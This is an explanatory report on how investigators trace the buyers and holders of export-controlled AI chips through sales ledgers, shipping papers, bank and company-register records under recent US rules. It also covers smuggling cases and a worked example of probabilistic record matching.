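# Tracing the Owners of High-End AI Chips Through Buyer and Transaction Records

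## What does it mean to trace the owner of an AI chip?

Tracing the owner of an AI chip means using sale and shipment records to work out who bought it and who has it now. These chips are processors built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, and are powerful enough to fall under export controls, the laws that limit what companies may send abroad. Gaming cards can run AI software too, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reserves the term "AI chips" for high-end parts of the kind that data centers use. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD sells a rival line. Both are American companies that outsource manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan.

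Customers can buy this computing power in small or large units. Some models come as a single card that fits an ordinary server. More often, a server maker mounts eight chips in one machine and sells them together, and Nvidia's recent designs fill a rack with 72 chips wired to work together. Reliable prices are scarce. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* describes a New York Times investigation in which a trader showed reporters evidence of a 2024 shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China. That is about $50,000 a chip on the black market, so a lawful buyer probably paid less. At that price, the chips in an eight-chip server would cost about $400,000 and those in a 72-chip rack about $3.6 million, though the rack holds newer chips and the real figure will differ.

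Each product carries a serial number, which the maker, the shipper and the data center can all record in their inventories. A serial number on a sticker is easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment described in Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), prosecutors allege that smugglers put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers so the dummies could stand in for real servers already in China. Nvidia's recent data-center chips also contain a private cryptographic key, fixed in the hardware during production. When a remote computer sends such a chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and anyone with the matching certificate can check the signature. This process, called attestation, is far harder to fake than a sticker, but it works only while the chip is running and connected.

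Neither the number nor the key contains an owner's name, so a chip can be linked to its owner only if someone recorded, at each sale, which chip went to which buyer. An unbroken series of these records from the factory to the present holder is called a chain of custody.

### From the designer to the data center

The shortest route is a single sale from Nvidia to one of the largest cloud companies, which place very large orders and are known to Nvidia. Other customers buy from a server maker, and Avellar and Grunewald name Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. Much of the remaining trade passes through distributors, which are wholesalers. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, often small firms, that buy chips or servers and sell them on. There are a great many resellers across the world.

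A chip may go from Nvidia to a server maker, then inside a finished server to a distributor, a reseller, and finally the company that uses it. Each firm records its own supplier and customer but may know little about anyone further along the chain, and visibility falls with every resale. To reconstruct the whole path, an investigator needs records from four or five firms, possibly in as many countries, and false records from just one of them can lead the investigator to the wrong company.

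The law only partly makes up for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting, re-exporting and transferring controlled goods. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under these rules, Nvidia or a server maker is liable for a later resale only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to send the chips somewhere forbidden. But a seller must inquire when a transaction shows a red flag, a sign that the goods may be meant for a forbidden user, use or place, and it may not "self-blind" by avoiding inconvenient information. The rules also bind foreign resellers. BIS can impose a civil penalty on such a firm by its own decision, but a criminal case requires an indictment and, usually, an extradition.

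Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through every resale is not feasible. They would use document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers. This is a large concession because it leaves out later resales, where a chip with clean paperwork can most easily change hands unnoticed.

Diversion means moving a chip, after an apparently lawful purchase, to a place, owner or use that the law or the terms of sale forbid. Because the purchase looks lawful, a record of the first buyer may reveal very little about the present holder. The scale of diversion is uncertain but not trivial. Epoch AI, a research group, counts allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to the computing power of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025.

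### Five questions about one chip

People who ask whose chip this is may want to know who paid for it, who owns it now, who ultimately controls that owner, where the chip is, or who uses it.

Suppose a trading company in Hong Kong wires the money for ten servers. The purchase order names a small company in Malaysia, which becomes the legal owner. A technology group in Shenzhen controls the Malaysian company through two holding companies. The servers are in a data center in Thailand, whose operator rents out floor space and has no claim to the machines. A software firm in Singapore rents the computing power by the hour, and its engineers run jobs on the servers. An investigator with the bank transfer would name the Hong Kong firm, and one with the purchase order would name the Malaysian firm. An inspector who visited the data center would meet the Thai operator. All three would have accurate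 evidence, but none would have identified the Shenzhen group that controls the legal owner.

The example is invented, but its elements are common. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide, summarizes recent American cases in which prosecutors describe straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and payments from Chinese companies that the shipping papers did not list as recipients.

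A method that settles one of the five questions can leave the others open. Avellar and Grunewald examine a technique that measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted computers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is nearby, and attestation proves which chip is responding. This establishes the chip's location but not its owner. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller investigates who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The check can expose a concealed parent company before the sale but cannot follow the chip afterward. Avellar and Grunewald sort such methods by location, end user and end use. These categories are convenient for inspectors but too coarse for tracing owners, because "end user" covers both a company that acquires chips and one that merely gets access to the chips' computing power.

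Attribution, the conclusion that a given chip belongs to a given owner, mostly concerns legal ownership and the control behind it. Control is harder to establish, because a company's beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls it, may not appear on any invoice. The beneficial owner may also be a private individual, whereas the main American test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singapore firm owned by one Chinese citizen, with no parent company, is therefore a harder case than the Malaysian subsidiary in the example.

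### US controls since October 2022

BIS issued broad controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022, mainly out of concern about China, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters needed a license to ship these chips to China, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. The revision extended the license requirement to companies in other countries whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and it was unclear which of the older rules still applied. As late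 as May 31, 2026, BIS had to confirm that a sale to any company with an ultimate parent in China needs a license, wherever the company is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), officials disputed whether a gap in the rules had ever existed.

Meanwhile, BIS had loosened its rules for some exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, allows case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that an independent American laboratory will test the goods before they leave. The recipient must screen its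 own customers. The exporter must also list remote users who are, or whose ultimate parent is, in China or seven other places. License applications for more powerful chips such as the B200, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, still face a presumption of denial.

Exporters who are allowed to apply for a license may still face barriers to trade. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff that the president imposed at the same time on chips of this class that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. It also cites reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told Chinese firms not to buy them unless necessary.

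The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally repeals the framework of January 2025 and requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also goes further than the January policy in controlling who uses a chip. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere, that provides significant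 computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 of them across all the sites an operator links together. The requirement also applies when a data center takes on such customers later, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centers that served them before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. Recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt. These rules, the January policy on the H200, and the older license requirements for China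 and other listed countries are all in force in December 2026.

Congress may soon add to them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of bills that would further restrict chip sales to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three that the House has added to its annual defense bill, which is not yet law.

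### Two reasons to trace chips

The immediate reason to trace owners is export enforcement. A license requirement that depends on the buyer's ultimate parent has little effect unless someone can identify that parent, and BIS cannot do all of this itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully fix the problem. They are therefore interested in checks that exporters or outside auditors could carry out, often on documents companies already hold.

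A more distant reason for tracing owners is a possible international agreement on AI, under which governments would have to account for the chips they have. Sastry and colleagues explain that governments might regulate AI through its hardware because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and only a few companies can produce them. They discuss an international registry of AI chips as one option, but disagree among themselves about which options, if any, would be desirable. They also warn that such measures could threaten personal privacy and leak commercial secrets.

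The two purposes require different things of the records. A prosecutor needs strong proof about particular transactions and can win a case while knowing nothing about other chips. An agreement would depend on coverage, the share of all chips for which records name an owner. The records would have to include lawful chips and the many that never leave the United States and so never appear in an export record. If records named the right owner for nine chips in ten, enforcement officials would have more leads than they could follow, but the parties to a treaty would still have to worry about the remaining tenth.

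Export enforcement now also affects any later count of chips. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test verification methods that an agreement could use, and they note that diverted chips are hard to find or recover. Chips that disappear in 2026 and still work when an agreement takes effect would be missing from its first inventory.

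## Which records show who bought a chip, and who holds them?

No company or agency keeps a single file that tracks a chip from the factory to its present owner. Companies make separate records when they sell, ship, pay for, install or repair a chip, and most of these records stay with the company that created them. The table gives the retention periods set by American law, where there are any.

| Record | Who makes it | Main contents | Who can normally see it | How long it lasts | What it can answer |
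|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ledger and serial-number list | Chip designer or server maker | Customer, model, quantity, price, date, often serial numbers | The seller | Five years if the sale involves an export | Who bought the chip first |
| Warranty or repair file | Designer, server maker or service firm | Serial number, fault, contact person, return address | The service provider | No general rule | Who has the chip at the time of repair, and where |
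| Distributor's or reseller's invoice | Distributor or reseller | Buyer, goods, price, billing and delivery addresses | The two parties to the sale | Five years if the sale involves an export | Who bought the chip at that step |
| Export license application | Exporter | Purchaser, recipients, end user, quantity, stated use | BIS and the agencies that review licenses | BIS has the electronic copy | Who is supposed to own and use the chip |
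| Export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder | Parties, goods, quantity, value, destination | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs | Five years in the parties' own files | Who is supposed to receive the chip, and where |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier or freight forwarder | Shipper, recipient, description of goods, route | The parties to the shipment and customs | Five years for exports | Where the crate went |
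| Import declaration | Importer or its customs broker | Importer, goods, value, origin | Customs in the importing country | Depends on the country | Who brought the chip in |
| Company register entry | The company itself | Name, number, address, directors, sometimes shareholders | The public, in many countries | Usually at least the life of the company | Who controls the buyer, at best |
| Payment record | The banks on both sides | Payer, payee, amount, date | The banks and their customers | Generally five years | Who paid |
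| Data center inventory | Operator or owner of the machines | Serial number, rack, sometimes the owner | The operator and its customer | No general rule | Where the chip is, and sometimes who owns it |

### Sellers' books and repair files

The sales records of Nvidia and the server makers are the closest thing to a list of first owners. Grunewald and Fist explain in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that large orders often involve a negotiation among the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia. Nvidia may therefore know the intended customer even when another firm sends the invoice. For a smaller order through a distributor, Nvidia's records may list only the distributor. A customer's address also doesn't reliably show where the chips went. Nvidia concedes in its latest annual report that "the end customer and shipping location may be different," a passage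 Caro quotes in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune.

BIS's *Part 762*, the record-keeping chapter of the EAR, sets out which of these records a company must keep. It covers exports and any later resale or diversion that the company knows about. The company must keep its contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records for five years from the latest of the export, the last resale it knows of, or the end of the transaction. A server maker that exported a server in mid-2023 and heard nothing more about it may therefore destroy the file in mid-2028, when the chips inside could still be running.

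The same chapter requires exporters to keep serial numbers for certain firearms but not for chips. A company that prints chip serial numbers on its invoices must keep the invoices, but the chapter does not require it to print the numbers. Companies that store their records as digital images must be able to find a transaction by a party's name, a country or a document's reference number, but not by serial number. An investigator who has only a seized chip therefore depends on how well the maker manages its own inventory.

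A repair file can be more useful than a ledger because it is newer. Whoever sends in a broken chip usually holds it or works for the holder. But BIS exempts warranty certificates from its retention rules, except for firearms, and people with diverted chips have good reason to avoid official repair shops. BIS treats two things as red flags: a customer's refusal of routine installation or maintenance, and a request to service a controlled product whose license history is unclear.

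A lack of repairs could also be a clue. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a buyer of 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. A year with no returns would be surprising, though the buyer might have its own spares or use an independent repairer.

Nvidia does not automatically see the invoices of distributors and resellers. Grunewald and Fist report that, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, some chip companies regularly audit their distributors' sales data and contractually forbid customers from reselling. The association did not name the companies or say which practices each one follows.

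### Export and shipping papers

Before a controlled chip leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must submit an export filing through a government system, which issues a number as proof of filing. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read these filings, but the public cannot. If the shipment needs a license, BIS also has the application, which lists the quantity and the end user.

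BIS definitions separate the buyer of an item from the firms that only handle it. The purchaser is the person abroad who has agreed to buy the item, and the intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a bank or a forwarder, that helps deliver it. The ultimate consignee is the party that finally receives it. An honest filing often names a different party for each role. When a freight forwarder is listed as the final recipient, something is probably wrong, and BIS lists this as a red flag.

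Both records can depend on unverified statements by the buyer. An exporter may rely on what the customer has told it, and repeat those statements in its government filings, unless a red flag obliges it to check. An invoice, a license application and an export filing can therefore agree because all three repeat the same false statement. The government's records also add up shipments over time, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and do not show what a site contains today.

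Shipping papers come from people with less stake in the sale than the buyer and seller. An air waybill, for goods sent by air, or a bill of lading, for goods sent by sea or other transport, describes the contents and names the parties. The carrier's tracking data show where the crate went, and a warehouse's receiving report shows whether it arrived and how many units it held. A Census Bureau rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires everyone in the transaction, including the carrier, to keep these documents for five years after the export.

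A carrier knows where it took a crate but usually copies the description of the contents from the shipper. Grunewald and Fist collect press interviews in which Chinese chip sellers describe relabeling shipments as tea or toys. Investigators can also check export records against import declarations. For example, if Malaysian customs shares its data, and it has no entry matching an exporter's reported shipment of servers to Malaysia, the investigator has a lead.

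Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, meaning a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat them without help. The rating is their own judgment and no one has tested it, but it seems fair for documents that mostly contain the buyer's own claims. Tracking data and receiving reports deserve somewhat more trust, since forging them usually requires help from another company.

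### Registers, banks and data centers

A company register can provide the address, directors and, in some countries, shareholders of a company named on an invoice, but it cannot show that the company does any business. Grunewald and Fist estimate that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it does. The registration date may be the most revealing part of the entry. Morrison Foerster advises banks to watch for new companies that begin making large payments soon after the government tightens its export rules.

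Banks have the best evidence of who paid. They also have to know their customers, so a bank may have the name of a beneficial owner who isn't on any invoice. That name can be out of date. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence* (2020), guidance from the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau, a bank must update the information when its monitoring reveals a relevant change, but otherwise it may decide whether to review a customer regularly based on the risk.

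Banks often lack knowledge of the goods. BIS acknowledges in its guidance to financial institutions that exporters generally know more than banks about whether an item is controlled. Banks still must not ignore what they see, and the law firm MassPoint explains that they must inquire when the circumstances suggest a violation. Morrison Foerster also warns banks to look for a payer that does not appear in the shipping documents and has no evident commercial link to the deal. A bank may see only the payer and a carrier only the recipient, but the seller normally sees both because it takes the money and arranges the delivery.

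The best paper record of a chip's location is the data center's own inventory, which typically lists the serial number and rack of each machine. US record-keeping rules do not generally require such an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald describe an exception for Data Center Validated End Users, foreign data centers that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a separate license each time. These data centers must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. For a data center outside this program, BIS can compare a serial number on the rack only with whatever the exporter reported.

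A shell company can hide the real buyer even when the records agree. Grunewald and Fist recount an investigation by the technology news outlet The Information into a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s. The buyer was a company in eastern China. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the chips left for China. On the day the chips arrived in Malaysia, the invoice, the register entry and the data center's inventory could all have matched, and an inspector would have found the chips in place. Comparing the invoice with the source of the money might have revealed the Chinese buyer.

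### What sellers must ask their buyers

Sellers learn about buyers partly because the law requires them to ask, but the requirement is limited. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells exporters that they have no general duty to verify, or "go behind," a customer's statements. Unless another rule expressly requires checks, they must inquire only when there is a red flag. If the answers explain the problem, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the exporter should refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

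Some of the 29 red flags in the guidance describe the typical shell company well: a customer that has little or no business background, does not understand the product but still wants it, or offers cash for something very expensive. Another red flag is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS applies this one particularly to goods such as advanced computing items, because their sellers would typically know who the owner or user is. Read broadly, it would cover many sales to distributors that buy stock before they have a customer. But the guidance gives a narrower example, a request to ship chip-making equipment to a distributor that has no factory. A seller could therefore argue that ordinary stock orders raise no flag.

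One flag is that a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods. An exporter that knows of such an owner must find out how large the owner's share is. If it cannot, it may have to apply for a license. BIS suspended this duty in November 2025, and the suspension is due to end on November 9, 2026.

BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a remark to a salesperson may be enough to establish it. The guidance therefore forbids companies from telling sales staff not to discuss where the goods are really going.

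For years the wide definition had less effect in practice than its wording allowed. Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025 that BIS could impose civil penalties without proof that a company positively knew of a violation, but was reportedly reluctant to do so. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with a maker of chip-design software over exports to China. BIS's part of it rested on what the company had "reason to know," and Carlson sees the case as an escalation. The precedent is significant, but the case involved software, and a handful of settlements cannot show that BIS will treat chip sellers the same way.

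A KYC file usually consists mostly of what the buyer says about itself. Avellar and Grunewald find that exporters typically collect a name, an address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and only sometimes check them against a business registry. Even an unverified file is of some use to an investigator, because it records what the buyer claimed and when.

Two special regimes require more information. One is the H200 licensing policy, which requires customer screening and a list of remote users. According to Morrison Foerster, the license conditions also restrict service to companies on the Entity List and to military-intelligence users, wherever they are. An H200 license file is therefore one of the few records that may show who uses a chip, but it covers only chips exported lawfully under this policy.

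The other regime applies to chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to make manufacturers such as TSMC vet new customers more carefully. Under the resulting rule, 15 CFR 743.9, a factory must report to BIS every quarter on certain chip designers it supplies, giving the designer's name, address and contact person, the products, and the quantity sold. The factory also fills in a form with 21 yes-or-no questions, including whether the designer lacks a website, whether its email address lacks the company's domain name, whether any parent company is in an arms-embargoed country, and whether money comes from a country with no other part in the deal. The Malaysian broker's shell company would have easily passed the first two, but the question about payments might have exposed it.

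These reports help detect a designer that secretly orders chips for somebody else, but they do not identify who buys the finished chips. They may also leave out designers that BIS has already approved. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* that since April 13, 2026, a designer without approval keeps the "authorized" status that triggers the reports for only 180 days after it applies. The reports therefore cover fewer designers than before.

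### The dispute over who must know

Critics of the chip industry argue that sellers know little about who ends up with their chips because they benefit from not knowing. Grunewald and Fist base this argument on the law. A violation is a crime only if it is willful, and officials consider factors such as willfulness and negligence when deciding civil penalties. They argue that once a company has done the limited checks that protect it, learning more about the final owner adds costs and brings no benefit. Caro argues from history that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone who wanted computing power, and that its business never required it to find out where the chips ended up.

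The legal argument is good, but weaker than it was in mid-2025. A company that deliberately avoids learning who its customers are breaks the ban on self-blinding, and BIS has now shown that it will sometimes penalize a company for what it had reason to know. Nvidia has also replied that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit." Grunewald and Fist take this point seriously, since widespread smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to the countries that smugglers use, as it did in November 2026. But this incentive is limited because the whole industry shares the cost of new restrictions while each seller keeps the profit on its own sales. Nvidia has more reason to care than a small reseller because it has most of the market.

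Nvidia has changed its account of whether its chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully, according to Caro. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages." *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) likewise reports that he blamed a supply chain with many tiers. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and was improving its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

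The senators were reluctant to accept that the supply chain was to blame. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the opening statements. The chairman, Republican Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight," and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents and correspondence. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and of lying to the public to justify sales to China.

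Jensen Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), contains Nvidia's fullest defense. He describes a global team that evaluates sales and looks for red flags, a new chief compliance officer, a new vice president of global intelligence and a new board committee on export controls. Nvidia has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. Huang adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offers to share information with the government.

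According to the statement, Huang believes that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That may well be true, but under the EAR a company also has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability of diversion, even if its executives sincerely hope that none will occur. The statement does not address what Nvidia had reason to know.

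The difference matters most for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the center of the hearing. Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that press reports had since raised further questions, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he wrote that he had never given her confidential information. Investigators are still gathering the evidence needed to judge whether Nvidia should have known more.

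Two months earlier, on October 2, Dent wrote in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling. This secondhand account should carry less weight than a formal finding, but it suggests that parts of the government considered the company's checks inadequate before Huang conceded that smuggling was happening.

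The government is also partly responsible. BIS relies on sellers partly because it has few staff. Grunewald and Fist put its 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million and counted one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. More seriously, insiders alleged in CBS News's *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce," and department investigators turned to the FBI. If these allegations are correct, at least some of the failures came after investigators already had a case to pursue.

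The House Foreign Affairs Committee said on November 19 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to China's military, with the Commerce Department's approval, as Appel reports in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (2026). Approval normally follows an application that names the recipient, so officials would have known who the buyers were. The dispute is about their decision to allow the sales, and better records would not have settled it either.

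The seller in the first sale can most reasonably be expected to know who bought the chip, because it sees the order, the payment and the delivery address together. When a reseller later sells the chip, that reseller is in the same position. Nvidia has the market power to make resellers provide information as a condition of supply, but it cannot force a dishonest reseller to tell the truth.

### The gap for sales inside the United States

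Almost every government record described here begins with an export. If a distributor in California sells eight servers to a company in Texas, neither normally files anything with the federal government about the sale, so no agency receives the buyer's name, the quantity or the serial numbers. The distributor has an invoice, and the banks have a record of the transfer.

US customs may hold an earlier record of the chips. Most of them come from Taiwan, so someone usually had to declare them, or the servers containing them, when they entered the country. That declaration predates the Texas company's order and names the importer, which is often a manufacturer or distributor.

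Some export rules still apply to the seller. A company may not proceed with a sale if it knows a violation is about to occur, and BIS lists as a red flag a buyer who is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export. But a buyer who readily answers "domestic use" doesn't raise that flag, and smugglers know this. In a December 2025 case described by Morrison Foerster, prosecutors allege that a network used straw purchasers and American warehouses to make chips appear meant for customers in the United States or in permitted countries. In such a scheme, the first federal filing about the chips may be false, or there may be no filing at all.

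The gap is probably larger still for lawful trade. Caro notes, citing Nvidia's accounts, that customers headquartered in the United States provide more than two-thirds of the company's revenue. This is only a rough guide to where the chips are, because American companies put some of them in data centers abroad and the revenue includes products other than AI chips. But it suggests that a large share of the world's most powerful chips, perhaps most of them, reached their present owners without any federal record of the sale.

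## How do investigators get from a sale to the real owner?

Investigators can follow a chip's serial number from the factory through each sale toward the present holder, or start with a chip that has turned up where it should not be and work back toward the sale at which it left its lawful route. Most of the work is the same either way. They collect the records, compare serial numbers and quantities, and work out which names belong to the same company. Then they find out who owns that company and who paid, and check whether the buyer could really use what it bought.

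### Forward from the factory

Many buyers order whole servers, so the investigator first needs the server maker's build record, which links the server's serial number to those of its eight chips. Later invoices and packing lists may include only the server's number, or no number.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend two rounds of comparison for each export. The first covers the license or exemption, the export filing, the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use. The parties, quantities and destinations should agree in all of them. The second compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse receipts, to confirm that the goods moved as the exporter declared. They would do this for a random sample of chips, much as certifiers of sustainable commodities do, and think language models could handle much of the reading.

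If the records lack serial numbers, investigators can still compare quantities. A reseller's opening stock plus its purchases should equal its sales plus its closing stock. If it started with no servers, bought 60, sold 40 and has 12 in the warehouse, eight are unaccounted for. But identical servers are interchangeable on paper, so a reseller could divert a server it bought for one customer, deliver another in its place, and still have books that balance.

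### Backward from a misplaced chip

An inspector who finds a suspicious chip must first identify it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the serial number as a quick screen, then confirming the result with attestation, a cryptographic check that works on a running chip. They also suggest checking the labels for signs of tampering.

The maker can then look up the first buyer, and the investigator follows the sales forward until the records stop. The investigator also works backward from the current holder, whose invoice and bank transfer lead to its supplier and perhaps to the supplier's supplier. If the two trails meet, the chain of custody is complete. Otherwise, the investigator's next step is to question the companies on either side of the gap.

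A chip found where it shouldn't be also gives investigators a reason to look for the others sold with it. If it came from an order of 500, they would look for the other 499, although the buyer may have kept most of them and resold a few. Tracing backward is therefore efficient, but investigators can't start until somebody finds a chip. They can trace forward from any chip they choose, but they will spend most of their time on honest sales.

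### When are two names the same company?

Suppose a bank transfer from Hong Kong lists the payer as Wan Kiu Data Ltd, a company invented for this example. The Hong Kong company register has an entry for 雲橋數據有限公司. A Cantonese speaker might write the first two characters in Latin letters as Wan Kiu, a Mandarin speaker might write them as Yunqiao, and a translator might translate them as Cloud Bridge. Both records give the same address and a director of the same name. Deciding whether the two records refer to the same company is called entity resolution. A company registration number in both records would answer the question, but bank transfers and invoices often lack one.

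The standard method for matching records dates from 1969, when the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave earlier work a mathematical form. It assigns two probabilities to each field, such as the name or address. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same company. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different companies. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) points to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Each added point doubles the odds that the records match.

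*Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) also allows two values to count as agreeing if their similarity score is above some cut-off, which helps with misspelled names. To estimate m, an investigator can count how often the field agrees in pairs of records already known to match, as *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (2020) explains. The investigator can estimate u in the same way from known non-matches. Without such pairs, statisticians usually use an algorithm called expectation-maximization, according to *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019). It alternates between estimating which pairs match and updating the probabilities.

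The following values are invented, for a register of one million companies.

| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name, in Latin letters | 0.80 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | −2.3 |
| Address | 0.90 | 0.0001 | +13.1 | −3.3 |
| Director's name | 0.85 | 0.001 | +9.7 | −2.7 |

Software that compares Latin letters directly with Chinese characters will treat the names as different and give the pair a score of −2.3 + 13.1 + 9.7 = 20.5. If it first converts the Chinese name to its Cantonese spelling in Latin letters, the names will match and the score will rise to 35.8.

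Fellegi and Sunter's method has two thresholds. The investigator accepts pairs of records that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and has a person review the rest. The investigator sets the thresholds according to how many false matches and missed matches are tolerable. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes listing every possible combination of agreements and disagreements from the highest score to the lowest, then moving down from the top and up from the bottom until the errors reach their limits. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given limits, this leaves the fewest pairs for human review.

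Suppose the investigator tolerates one false match in every 20 searches of the register, or one in 20 million comparisons. Accepting pairs with three agreements (35.8 points) or a matching name and address (23.4) stays within that limit, but also accepting pairs with a matching address and director (20.5) would exceed it. The upper threshold can therefore be 22. If the investigator is also willing to miss 6 percent of true matches, the lower threshold can be 10, which rejects every pair with fewer than two agreements. Wan Kiu passes if the software converts the Chinese name, and otherwise goes to a human reviewer.

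The review is worthwhile because a score of 20.5 makes a match only about 60 percent likely. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular entry in the register is the right one are about one in a million, and the score multiplies those odds by roughly 1.5 million. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recommends this kind of probability as an easier way to interpret the method.

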